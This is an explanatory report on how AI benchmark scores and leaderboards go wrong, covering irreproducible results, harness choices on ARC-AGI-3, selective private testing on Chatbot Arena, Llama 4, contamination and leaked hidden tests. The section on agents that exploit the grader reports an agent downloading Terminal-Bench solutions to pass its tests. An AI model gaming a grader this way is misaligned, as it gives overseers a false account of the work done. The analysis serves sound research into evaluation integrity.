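On WikiFact, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. The test uses a temperature of 1.0, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has a probability *p* of getting a question right in any one run, then two runs agree when both are right or both are wrong:

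P(agree) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

At *p* = 0.5, the runs agree only half the time. If every question had the same *p*, 92% agreement would need a *p* of about 0.04 or 0.96. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which raises agreement. For example, two questions with *p* values of 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.5, but two runs agree on each of them 82% of the time. Chance could account for most of the WikiFact mismatches, though the official run used one answer per question and the rerun used five, which may have added to them.

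A few differences remained unexplained, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues suspect the serving software, but they couldn't rule out differences in the copy of the model or its numerical precision. They had unusually good records, including the answers to individual questions. With only the final scores, they could hardly have diagnosed the empty answers or the changed question set.

### How often published scores disagree

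Most published results can't be checked this way. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, using records from Every Eval Ever. It checked whether each result came with the temperature and maximum output length, plus a few more settings if the test involved agents. At least one of these settings was missing from 96.5% of the results.

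The records of developers' own scores were the least complete. The data included results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Developers may have disclosed some of these settings, since a setting in a footnote can get lost when someone copies the score into a database.

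Disagreement is harder to measure because so few results have a second source. The audit's main percentages also have different denominators.

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| A basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Only one party reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores from different parties diverge | 7.2% | The other 1.8% of those pairs, or about 900 |
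| Scores from different organisations diverge | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores for the same model, benchmark and metric |

Reuel and colleagues present the last two rows as equivalent, but the rows can give very different impressions. The 7.2% is about 65 pairs. The 181 groups can belong to at most 181 pairs, so it seems that around four-fifths or more of the 900 pairs had no two scores on the same metric and could not count as divergent, however much the parties' results differed. More than a third of the comparable pairs diverged, as did 94 of the 181 groups.

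The higher figure is therefore the better guide to what happens when two organisations report the same metric. But it comes from a small and unusual sample, because people are more likely to retest famous models and popular benchmarks. It can't be applied to the 98.2% of pairs that have only one source.

The audit flags scores as divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which for accuracy means five percentage points. This threshold doesn't account for sampling noise. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch saw differences of around six points without changing the setup, which would be enough for a flag. On a test with 10,000 questions, the standard error of a score is at most half a point, so a four-point gap would almost certainly be real, but the audit wouldn't flag it. The threshold is also lenient near the top of the scale. A model with 98.9% accuracy makes fewer than a fifth as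 many errors as one with 94%, but the audit wouldn't flag the gap because it is under five points.

Some of the flagged gaps may exist because one name covers different models or settings. In the audit's largest example, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, according to Hugging Face, and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from one billion parameters to 90 billion, so the two scores could easily belong to different models. GPT-5's scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. That gap could have a similar cause, because GPT-5 runs at several levels of reasoning effort.

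### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In 2026, OpenAI and the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark disagreed openly about how to test OpenAI's models. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize, which created the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested every model with the same minimal harness to make the comparison fair. GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading OpenAI model, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once this record passed 175,000 characters, the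 harness deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept Sol's reasoning from one action to the next, and it used "compaction", which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI said it used these settings in its own products.

ARC Prize then tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. The Provider Adapter in the table is a second harness that keeps the reasoning and uses compaction. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and cover games that are not public.

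| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher in the second harness with no extra reasoning than in the first harness with maximum reasoning. The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

This result supports OpenAI's explanation. The same independent organisation got both numbers, so the 37-point gap isn't due to who ran the test. Testing a model with the memory it has in ordinary use is also reasonable, but ARC Prize uses its standard harness to compare models without giving any of them software designed by its own developer. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

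OpenAI also has an interest in the answer. It advised people to compare models using tests run with its recommended settings, which would favour companies with good memory software. Such software can also help rival models. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the chip company Nvidia built a harness that let Claude Opus 5 complete every level, up from a score of 30.2%.

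### Honest difference and inflation

Two different scores can both be reported honestly if both parties say what they did and each score measures something worth knowing. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% meet that standard. The Provider Adapter relies on documented features that any OpenAI customer can use, and ARC Prize published the results at every effort level.

The most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still far above Sol's score. TNW admitted that its first article had made the same mistake. Both numbers were correct, but comparing them directly exaggerated the improvement.

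Other figures in OpenAI's launch post are harder to judge because they changed after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared saved copies of the page. One score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 started at 87.8%, fell to 78% within three hours and had risen to 83% by the next day. TNW identifies the test as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Astra's rate of false statements on another test went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%.

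OpenAI told Fortune that changes between a draft and the final version were normal, and that most tests have noise of a few percentage points. This is plausible for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the published post. The first number matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the second is close to its 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched from one run to the other. A rival's score also fell by almost ten points between the two versions, which noise of a few points explains less well.

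Outside experts disagreed about the motive. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, who both worked on *Evaluation Cards*, accused OpenAI of repeating tests under different conditions until the numbers improved. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought the changes looked like an ordinary last-minute rush, in which the model version, settings and grading are all still changing. Most of the edits favoured Astra, but two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know which runs OpenAI made and why it chose the ones it published. Chen suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.

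Some evidence suggests that developers don't usually inflate their scores outright. Epoch compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs and concluded that they generally match, with exceptions such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPQA Diamond is a short multiple-choice test with few settings to adjust, so this is much weaker evidence about tests for agents, where a developer has more legitimate choices and could make all of them in its own favour.

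### Weak baselines

A weak baseline can make a method look better than it is without changing its score. Authors usually run at least some of their baselines themselves, and they have more reason to spend time improving their own method.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined this in one narrow field, the use of machine learning to solve equations about fluids. They searched for every article that compared the speed of such a method with a standard numerical one, and found 82. In 76 of them, the authors claimed that machine learning was better. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 made a fair comparison, and two were doubtful.

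They applied two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds to get within 0.1% of the right answer, and a neural network takes one second to get within 5%. The network looks 100 times faster, but it is slower if the standard program can also get within 5% in half a second by using a coarser grid.

The second rule is to choose an efficient standard method. Choosing one takes expertise, because some numerical methods are orders of magnitude slower than others on the same problem, and an author may pick a slow one without knowing that a better one exists.

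McGreivy and Hakim then reran comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the standard method beat the machine-learning one. They had mostly chosen well-known articles on simpler problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. But the reruns show that correcting the baseline can reverse a paper's main conclusion.

The MetaLead paper by Timmer and colleagues has since applied the 79% figure to machine learning in general, citing it as the share of papers that compare only against weak baselines. But the original figure covers only articles that claimed to beat a standard method on fluid-related equations. It also excludes physics-informed neural networks, a popular approach that researchers already knew to be slower than standard methods.

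A weak baseline can do further damage if a curator copies it from the paper into a leaderboard. The low score then appears under the name of the older method, whose inventors had no part in the test.

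## How are leaderboards gamed?

A developer can climb a leaderboard without building a better system. The easiest way is to run many tests and publish only the best result. A developer can also tune a system to one test, train it on the test's answers, or fake the result. Faking a result is dishonest, but teams can do the rest without meaning to deceive anyone, which makes those methods harder to police.

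### The best of many runs

Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each of which would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. It tests every version on 1,000 questions. By chance, some versions will score above 70% and others below. The standard error, which measures the typical size of these deviations, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145

or 1.45 percentage points. On average, the highest of ten independent scores lies about 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The company can therefore expect its best version to score about 72.2%, although all ten are equally good. If it publishes only that score, its model will look 2.2 points better than it is.

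| Versions tested | Expected gain from publishing only the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points |

These figures assume independent errors. In practice, all ten versions would usually answer the same 1,000 questions, and similar models tend to get the same ones wrong. An easy set of questions raises all the scores together, so no one version stands out because of it. If the errors have correlation *ρ*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.75, the best of ten would gain about 1.1 points instead of 2.2.

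If the versions differ in quality, the highest score is more likely to belong to a better one, so part of the gain is deserved. A new set of questions can separate skill from luck, because a better version is more likely than a lucky one to do well again. A leaderboard that copies scores from papers has no second test, and usually no record of how many versions the authors tried.

### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

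In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of selection at Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of answers from unnamed models. They sampled the site's head-to-head comparisons from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's appeared shortly before the company released Llama 4. Including the Arena's separate vision leaderboard, Meta had 43. The companies saw each version's score and could keep it private.

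To see how much luck could affect a model's score, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. This 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

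Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and wrote that they began the study after noticing how rarely the Arena showed one of Cohere's models to visitors.

LMArena, the organisation that ran the site, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It didn't contest the count of 27, which is still in the abstract of the NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, though that abstract refers only to "one provider". LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company with both scores could still publish the 1,069 and drop the 1,052.

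The two sides disagreed more about the size of the gain. The paper says in one place that testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, since testing more versions should raise the best score by more. LMArena pointed out that the result depended on how much the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

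A rough calculation supports a figure closer to LMArena's. For a model that wins half its battles, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14 points. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, roughly the same as for the two Aya-Vision-8B scores, and the luckiest of 27 versions would gain about 22. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters liked the versions, so part of it would be deserved. But scores on the Arena are so close together that a small gain still matters. The 17-point gap between the identical copies made a difference of four places in the ranking.

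They also disagreed about whether the rules favoured large companies. LMArena said that any developer could test unreleased models, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several versions, which suggests that the policy had not made this clear. Singh, Nan and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, which may not have known they had the option.

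One of LMArena's objections was that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8% as the paper implied. The difference comes from how "open" is defined, since the lower figure counts only fully open-source models. The paper attributes 8.9% of the Arena's data to those models and another 29.7% to models with public weights but less open licences. The total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

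### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. A version of its Maverick model took second place on Chatbot Arena, but the public couldn't download that version. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. The Decoder cautioned that score differences on the Arena are often marginal, so the 30-place gap may overstate the difference in quality.

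LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, the model fell from second to fifth, so those features seem to explain only part of its advantage over the public version.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta said in its defence that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the Arena's rules didn't forbid customised models and that the entry's name ended in "Experimental". However, nothing there indicated that the score didn't apply to the model readers could download.

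Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this and attributed the model's uneven results to services that had not yet set it up properly. Grading also caused some of the uneven results. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, raised the smaller Llama 4 model's score on its index from 36 to 43 after it began accepting another answer format.

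Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times on leaving the company that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is strong evidence from a senior insider that the selection was deliberate, though he had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the original Llama. His account supports the charge that Meta mixed versions, but not that it trained on the tests.

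The same problem can arise on a leaderboard that collects scores from papers. If a company's launch post gives one model's coding score and another model's chat score under a single name, a curator will copy both into the tables under that name. The curator will have copied the scores correctly, but no single model achieved both.

### The Arena's rules since then

The site is now called Arena. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that gets a score before its model's release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be retested. This addresses the main problem with the Llama 4 entry. The table compares the policy, as of October 2026, with the five changes that Singh, Nan and colleagues asked for.

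| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no right to withdraw it | Developers receive the results of unreleased models privately and can withdraw those models |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers can test several versions, and the policy gives no number |
| Remove open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose models for battles fairly, with priority for uncertain scores | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for "user experience" among other things |
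| List all the models removed | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

Arena allows selection but tries to dilute its effect. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it receives enough votes after release. In its reply to the paper, LMArena had promised to do this only when a company tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but has no stated vote threshold.

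If the old votes stay in the total, the number of votes determines how much of a lucky bonus remains. Suppose a model has gained 11 points by luck after 3,000 votes, and then gets 2,000 new ones. The old votes are three-fifths of the total, so roughly 6 or 7 of the 11 points would remain. Counting only votes from after the release would remove the whole bonus at once, but the score would be less precise until enough new votes came in.

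### Learning a test from its scores

Developers can also learn about a hidden test by submitting to it repeatedly. Competition sites such as Kaggle keep the answers secret but return a score for each submission, and each score reveals a little about the answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how much a determined participant could learn this way. If a test has yes-or-no answers, someone who submits many random sets of answers will find that some score slightly above 50%. Taking the majority vote of those sets on each question gives a higher score than any one of them alone.

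In their experiment, the leaderboard used 4,000 answers and left out another 8,000. The combined guess scored well above 50% on the leaderboard but no better than a coin toss on the other 8,000, because it was fitted only to the 4,000 answers the leaderboard used.

Participants have other motives for gaming a leaderboard besides a prize. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) mentions that someone might inflate a public score to discourage rivals from making a final submission, or reconstruct the hidden answers to get more training data.

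Kaggle's main defence is to score the public leaderboard on one part of the hidden answers during the competition and the final ranking on another. The site also limits how often people can submit. These measures protect the final ranking but not the public one, and a research benchmark has no closing date on which to switch to unused answers.

Blum and Hardt proposed a method called the Ladder to protect the public scores. The Ladder publishes a participant's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it shows the old score again. The table gives an invented example with a margin of one point and published scores rounded to whole numbers.

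| Submission | Actual score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 80% |
| 3 | 79.1% | 80% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 81% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 81% |
| 6 | 82.4% | 82% |

The participant can't tell that submission 2 was better than submission 3, so they can't learn from small, accidental differences. With a one-point margin, the published score can also rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are, which sharply limits how much information about the answers can leak.

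For *k* submissions and *n* test questions, Blum and Hardt proved that with high probability the error in the best published score is at most of the order of

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

With Kaggle's ordinary method, an attacker can make the leaderboard's error grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test questions. Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies √*k* by ten. On a test with 4,000 questions, the same increase raises the Ladder's upper bound on the error by only about 11%.

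A larger margin leaks less information but hides more real progress. Blum and Hardt therefore also designed a version that sets the margin automatically. It compares each new submission with the previous best on every question and requires an improvement larger than chance would usually produce.

They ran this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences could have been due to chance. But the original competition had shown little overfitting (fitting the quirks of one test in ways that don't carry over to new data), so the trial shows only that the Ladder did no harm there. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting on small tests.

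The Ladder needs an operator who controls the scoring. A site like Papers With Code couldn't have used it, because authors had already seen their exact scores before anyone entered them on the site.

### How much harm repeated testing has done

Researchers had good reason to expect serious overfitting on the older image benchmarks, because thousands of people had adjusted their models to the same public test images for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) checked for it by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using images from the original sources and following the original instructions for choosing and labelling them.

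Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model stayed first as its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and one of the weaker models stayed 31st as its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

If years of tuning had caused the drops, the newest and highest-ranked models should have lost the most. They lost less. On CIFAR-10, the relationship was roughly

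new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

Two models that scored 90% and 95% on the old test would score about 79.4% and 87.9% on the new one, so a 5-point lead would grow to 8.5 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images for ImageNet, the models scored almost exactly the same as on the original test.

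Roelofs and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result on a larger scale. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. There are exceptions, however. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows several competitions with large gaps between public and private scores, and calls the M5 sales-forecasting contest a classic case. The public and private tests in a forecasting contest can cover different periods, so some of the gap may come from changes in sales.

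Blum and Hardt suggested an explanation for the good news: researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best behave much as the Ladder does, even when no rule requires it. This should work less well when a test is small and people consult it often. By 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), developers had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks in an ARC Prize test. The standard error of a 50% score on 100 tasks is five points, so luck can affect scores much more than on an ImageNet test with tens of thousands of images. The organisers acknowledged the risk.

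### Many ways to be best

The explanation also assumes a single ranking. Many current leaderboards show a score for each of several tasks, and readers can care about any combination of them. A submission that isn't the best overall may still set a record for some combination, so the leaderboard reveals more.

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) calculated how much this reduces protection. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of test questions needed to keep the best scores accurate grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does with the Ladder. But if the number of criteria also grows, even if only as fast as that logarithm, the number of questions needed rises to the order of √*k* for *k* submissions, the same as for answering every adaptive question accurately.

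They also attacked copies of four real leaderboards, using half of the data for feedback and the other half as a check. The attacker tried many random rules for choosing which of two language models should answer each question, then merged the successful rules. The table shows how often the resulting system ranked first on the feedback half but not on the other half.

| False winners | Feedback only on overall records | Feedback on task-by-task records |
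|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |

In the last column, the attacker saw a submission's score on every task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on all of them. This raised the success rate on all four leaderboards, most of all on HELM Lite. But the attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than an operator who reviews submissions would accept. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Removing the task scores would be a poor remedy, because readers need them to choose a model for a particular job.

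### Practising for the test

A developer can prepare for a test without seeing its hidden questions by writing thousands of similar ones and training on those, a practice known as benchmaxxing. Chatbot Arena provides unusually good material because companies see the questions that visitors ask their models. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of questions modelled on the Arena's, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

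LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 questions and that a language model, not a person, judges the answers. The experiment therefore can't show how many places a company would gain on the Arena itself, but it does show that training on the right kind of question can double a score without making a model much better at anything else.

Researchers can look for benchmaxxing by changing the tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated an experiment of this kind by Lo and Lo, who had modified 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updated the tests to match.

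| Tasks solved on the first attempt | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% |

The paper presents the drops as a sign of overfitting, but the modified tasks may just be harder, as the new ImageNet images were. A change in the gap between models would be stronger evidence. Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5, but with only 89 tasks, that could easily be chance.

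### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train language models on huge collections of web pages and code, and people post benchmarks and their solutions online. It can also be deliberate, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Outsiders rarely see a model's training data, so they look for signs in its behaviour that it was trained on the test. They can check whether it assigns unusually high probability to the test's text, but it may also do so because the text is simple or resembles many others. They can give it the first half of a question and see if it supplies the second, although the second half can sometimes be guessed from the first. They can also write new questions of the same kind and see if its accuracy falls, but they then have to make the new questions as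 hard as the originals.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used stricter evidence in its experiments on 20 benchmarks and four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). Each model got a few solved examples and one test question, and then kept writing after its answer. The researchers counted another question from the same benchmark as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options and correct answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases.

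| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on all 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
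| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next four in their original order, reproducing the misspelling "examble". This is very hard to explain unless the test file, or a copy of it, was in the training data. The output doesn't show how the file got there. A company that collects public code could pick up HumanEval unintentionally, though developers can search their data for well-known tests and remove them.

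The ranking reverses in the last row of the table, where ERNIE drops from first to last. But marking a leaked question wrong assumes that the model could not have solved it without seeing it first. Readers can also use the published figures to calculate how ERNIE did on the questions it had not recited.

| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | All questions | Leaked questions marked wrong | Only the questions not recited |
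|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | About 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | About 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it didn't recite. It may be capable enough to have scored highly anyway, or it may have memorised those questions too without reciting them. The adjusted average is therefore a worst case, not an estimate of how capable the model is. But the experiment does show that ERNIE's first place may not reflect its ability.

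The strict matching rule also misses many leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and revised solutions. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, because the text had to match exactly. A model that has memorised the original problems has an advantage on both, so a low leak rate does not prove that the training data is clean. The rule can occasionally overstate leakage too. All four models had leak rates of 12% to 15% on WinoGrande, whose questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one from the other.

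### Models that know the hidden tests

Benchmarks for AI agents usually publish the task but hide the tests that check the result. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes how Schaeffer and Räuker found signs that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 had information about some of these tests in Terminal-Bench. In 23.3% of its attempts, its output included requirements that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. This never happened with the previous model, Kimi K3. When the researchers changed a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, K3.1 still followed the hidden rule.

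*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, with one attempt per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one possible hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 on one. One task was to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave the exact range of notes that the hidden test allowed each of the four voices, although the task didn't mention ranges.

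That example isn't conclusive, because music textbooks give similar ranges and an automatic judge did the counting. Good guessing is a less likely explanation when a model sticks to an old rule after the task contradicts it. The difference between the two Kimi models also suggests that something changed in training, though it doesn't show whether anyone at Moonshot AI intended the change.

### What leaderboards do about suspected models

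Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard let users report suspected contamination in public discussions. It flagged some models, and readers could hide these from the ranking. The public discussions let anyone see the evidence and gave the model's developers a place to respond. But the system relied on someone noticing the contamination, and people are more likely to investigate a surprising winner than a model in the middle of the table.

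*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) reports that the leaderboard also replaced its benchmarks when they became too easy. New questions limit contamination only until they spread across the web too. The same paper suggests using private tests or tests whose questions are regularly replaced. A private test keeps its questions out of ordinary web data, but its operator must run the models or trust the companies that do. Repeated scores also still leak information.

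A site that only collects scores has fewer options. Papers With Code could record that a model had used additional training data, but not whether that data included the test. Its successors could easily improve on this by linking each score to any contamination report. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asks developers to publish such reports routinely.

### Manipulated votes

On a leaderboard that ranks by votes, someone can simply vote dishonestly. Suppose a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 battles against equally strong opponents, and its supporters add 100 false wins. On the usual Elo scale, its rating rises by

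400 × log₁₀(1,600 / 1,500) ≈ 11 points

which is as much as LMArena's estimate of the gain from 50 private tests. If the model already had 30,000 votes, the same 100 would add only about one point. New models with few votes are therefore the easiest to push up or down, just when they attract the most attention.

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so a dishonest voter has to guess which model wrote each answer. That can be easy if a model has a distinctive style. The experimental version of Llama 4, for example, would probably have been recognisable by its long answers and emoticons. Operators can make manipulation harder by limiting how many votes each person can cast and by looking for voters who favour the same model far more often than others do.

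Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can recalculate scores and look for odd patterns in the released votes, but they can't check the rest. The calculation above shows how little manipulation would be needed, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

### Agents that exploit the grader

An automatic grader can pass an agent that has not done the work. The grader may check only a few cases, or the agent may have access to files that affect the result. An agent can look for such gaps without being told to. If its training rewarded passing tests, it may have learned to pass them by any available means.

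In one documented case, an agent downloaded solutions for Terminal-Bench. Its score came from a real run, and a second run might well have produced the same score. The cheating was visible only in the record of the agent's actions.

Terminal-Bench now scores such attempts as zero, but any old scores that curators have already copied to other leaderboards stay there until someone notices the correction. A link to the original entry helps if the original leaderboard keeps a visible note of the change instead of just removing the row.

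### False entries

Anyone with an account could edit Papers With Code, and so could have entered an invented score. Many leaderboards were so obscure that a plausible number might have gone unnoticed for years. Scores usually linked to a paper, which made inventing one riskier, but the site didn't require anyone to check the score against the paper.

Deliberate falsification on Papers With Code was clearly possible, but the survey by Zhao and colleagues is not evidence for or against it. They found plenty of wrong or strange pages on the site, including an empty leaderboard for "Question Answering on MNIST", although MNIST contains only pictures of digits. That page could have been a slip, a joke or a test of the submission form. They were cataloguing faults in how leaderboards operate, not looking for fraud, and a wrong number looks the same whether the contributor mistyped it or made it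 up.

An investigator could compare archived entries with the papers they cite and check whether the errors mostly favour the people who entered them. Honest copying mistakes should help and hurt a contributor's own models about equally often. However, a dishonest author could more easily have put the false number in the paper itself, and even a careful curator would then have copied it accurately and linked to the source.

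## Who keeps a leaderboard running, and what happens when they stop?

Most people who contribute to a leaderboard do so partly for their own benefit, which affects what they enter and how long they keep working on it.

### What contributors gain

| Who does the work | What they gain | What they tend to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Readers and citations for their paper | Their results that don't set a record |
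| Volunteers | A table they can use in their own work | Benchmarks outside their field |
| Benchmark makers | Wider use of their dataset | Updates, once they have moved on to other work |
| Platforms | Visitors, and more models and data to host | Slow checking that visitors never see |
| Companies with ranked models | Publicity | Their weaker versions and their rivals' scores |

The last column describes what the incentives encourage, and many contributors behave better than that. Volunteers have the weakest reason to continue. Even Ross Taylor, who owned part of Papers With Code, never wanted to index leaderboards again after spending a month doing it for the company.

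A platform's gain is less obvious than an author's. Niels Rogge works on a Hugging Face team that persuades researchers to move their models and datasets to the company's site from services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. *How I automate my own job at Hugging Face using agents* (Rogge, 2026) describes a program that checks new papers every night and sends their authors requests to upload their work. After one such request, the developers of PaddleOCR, a family of text-recognition models, moved all of their PaddleOCR models to the site. Rogge calls this a win for both sides, since the work becomes easier to find. A site that ranks research results also gives researchers another reason to visit the platform.

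Some entries benefit nobody who could add them. Suppose team A leads a benchmark with 84%, team B has 82% and team C has 78%.

- A fourth team tries an old method and gets 71%. The result could save others the trouble, but the team gains nothing by entering it.
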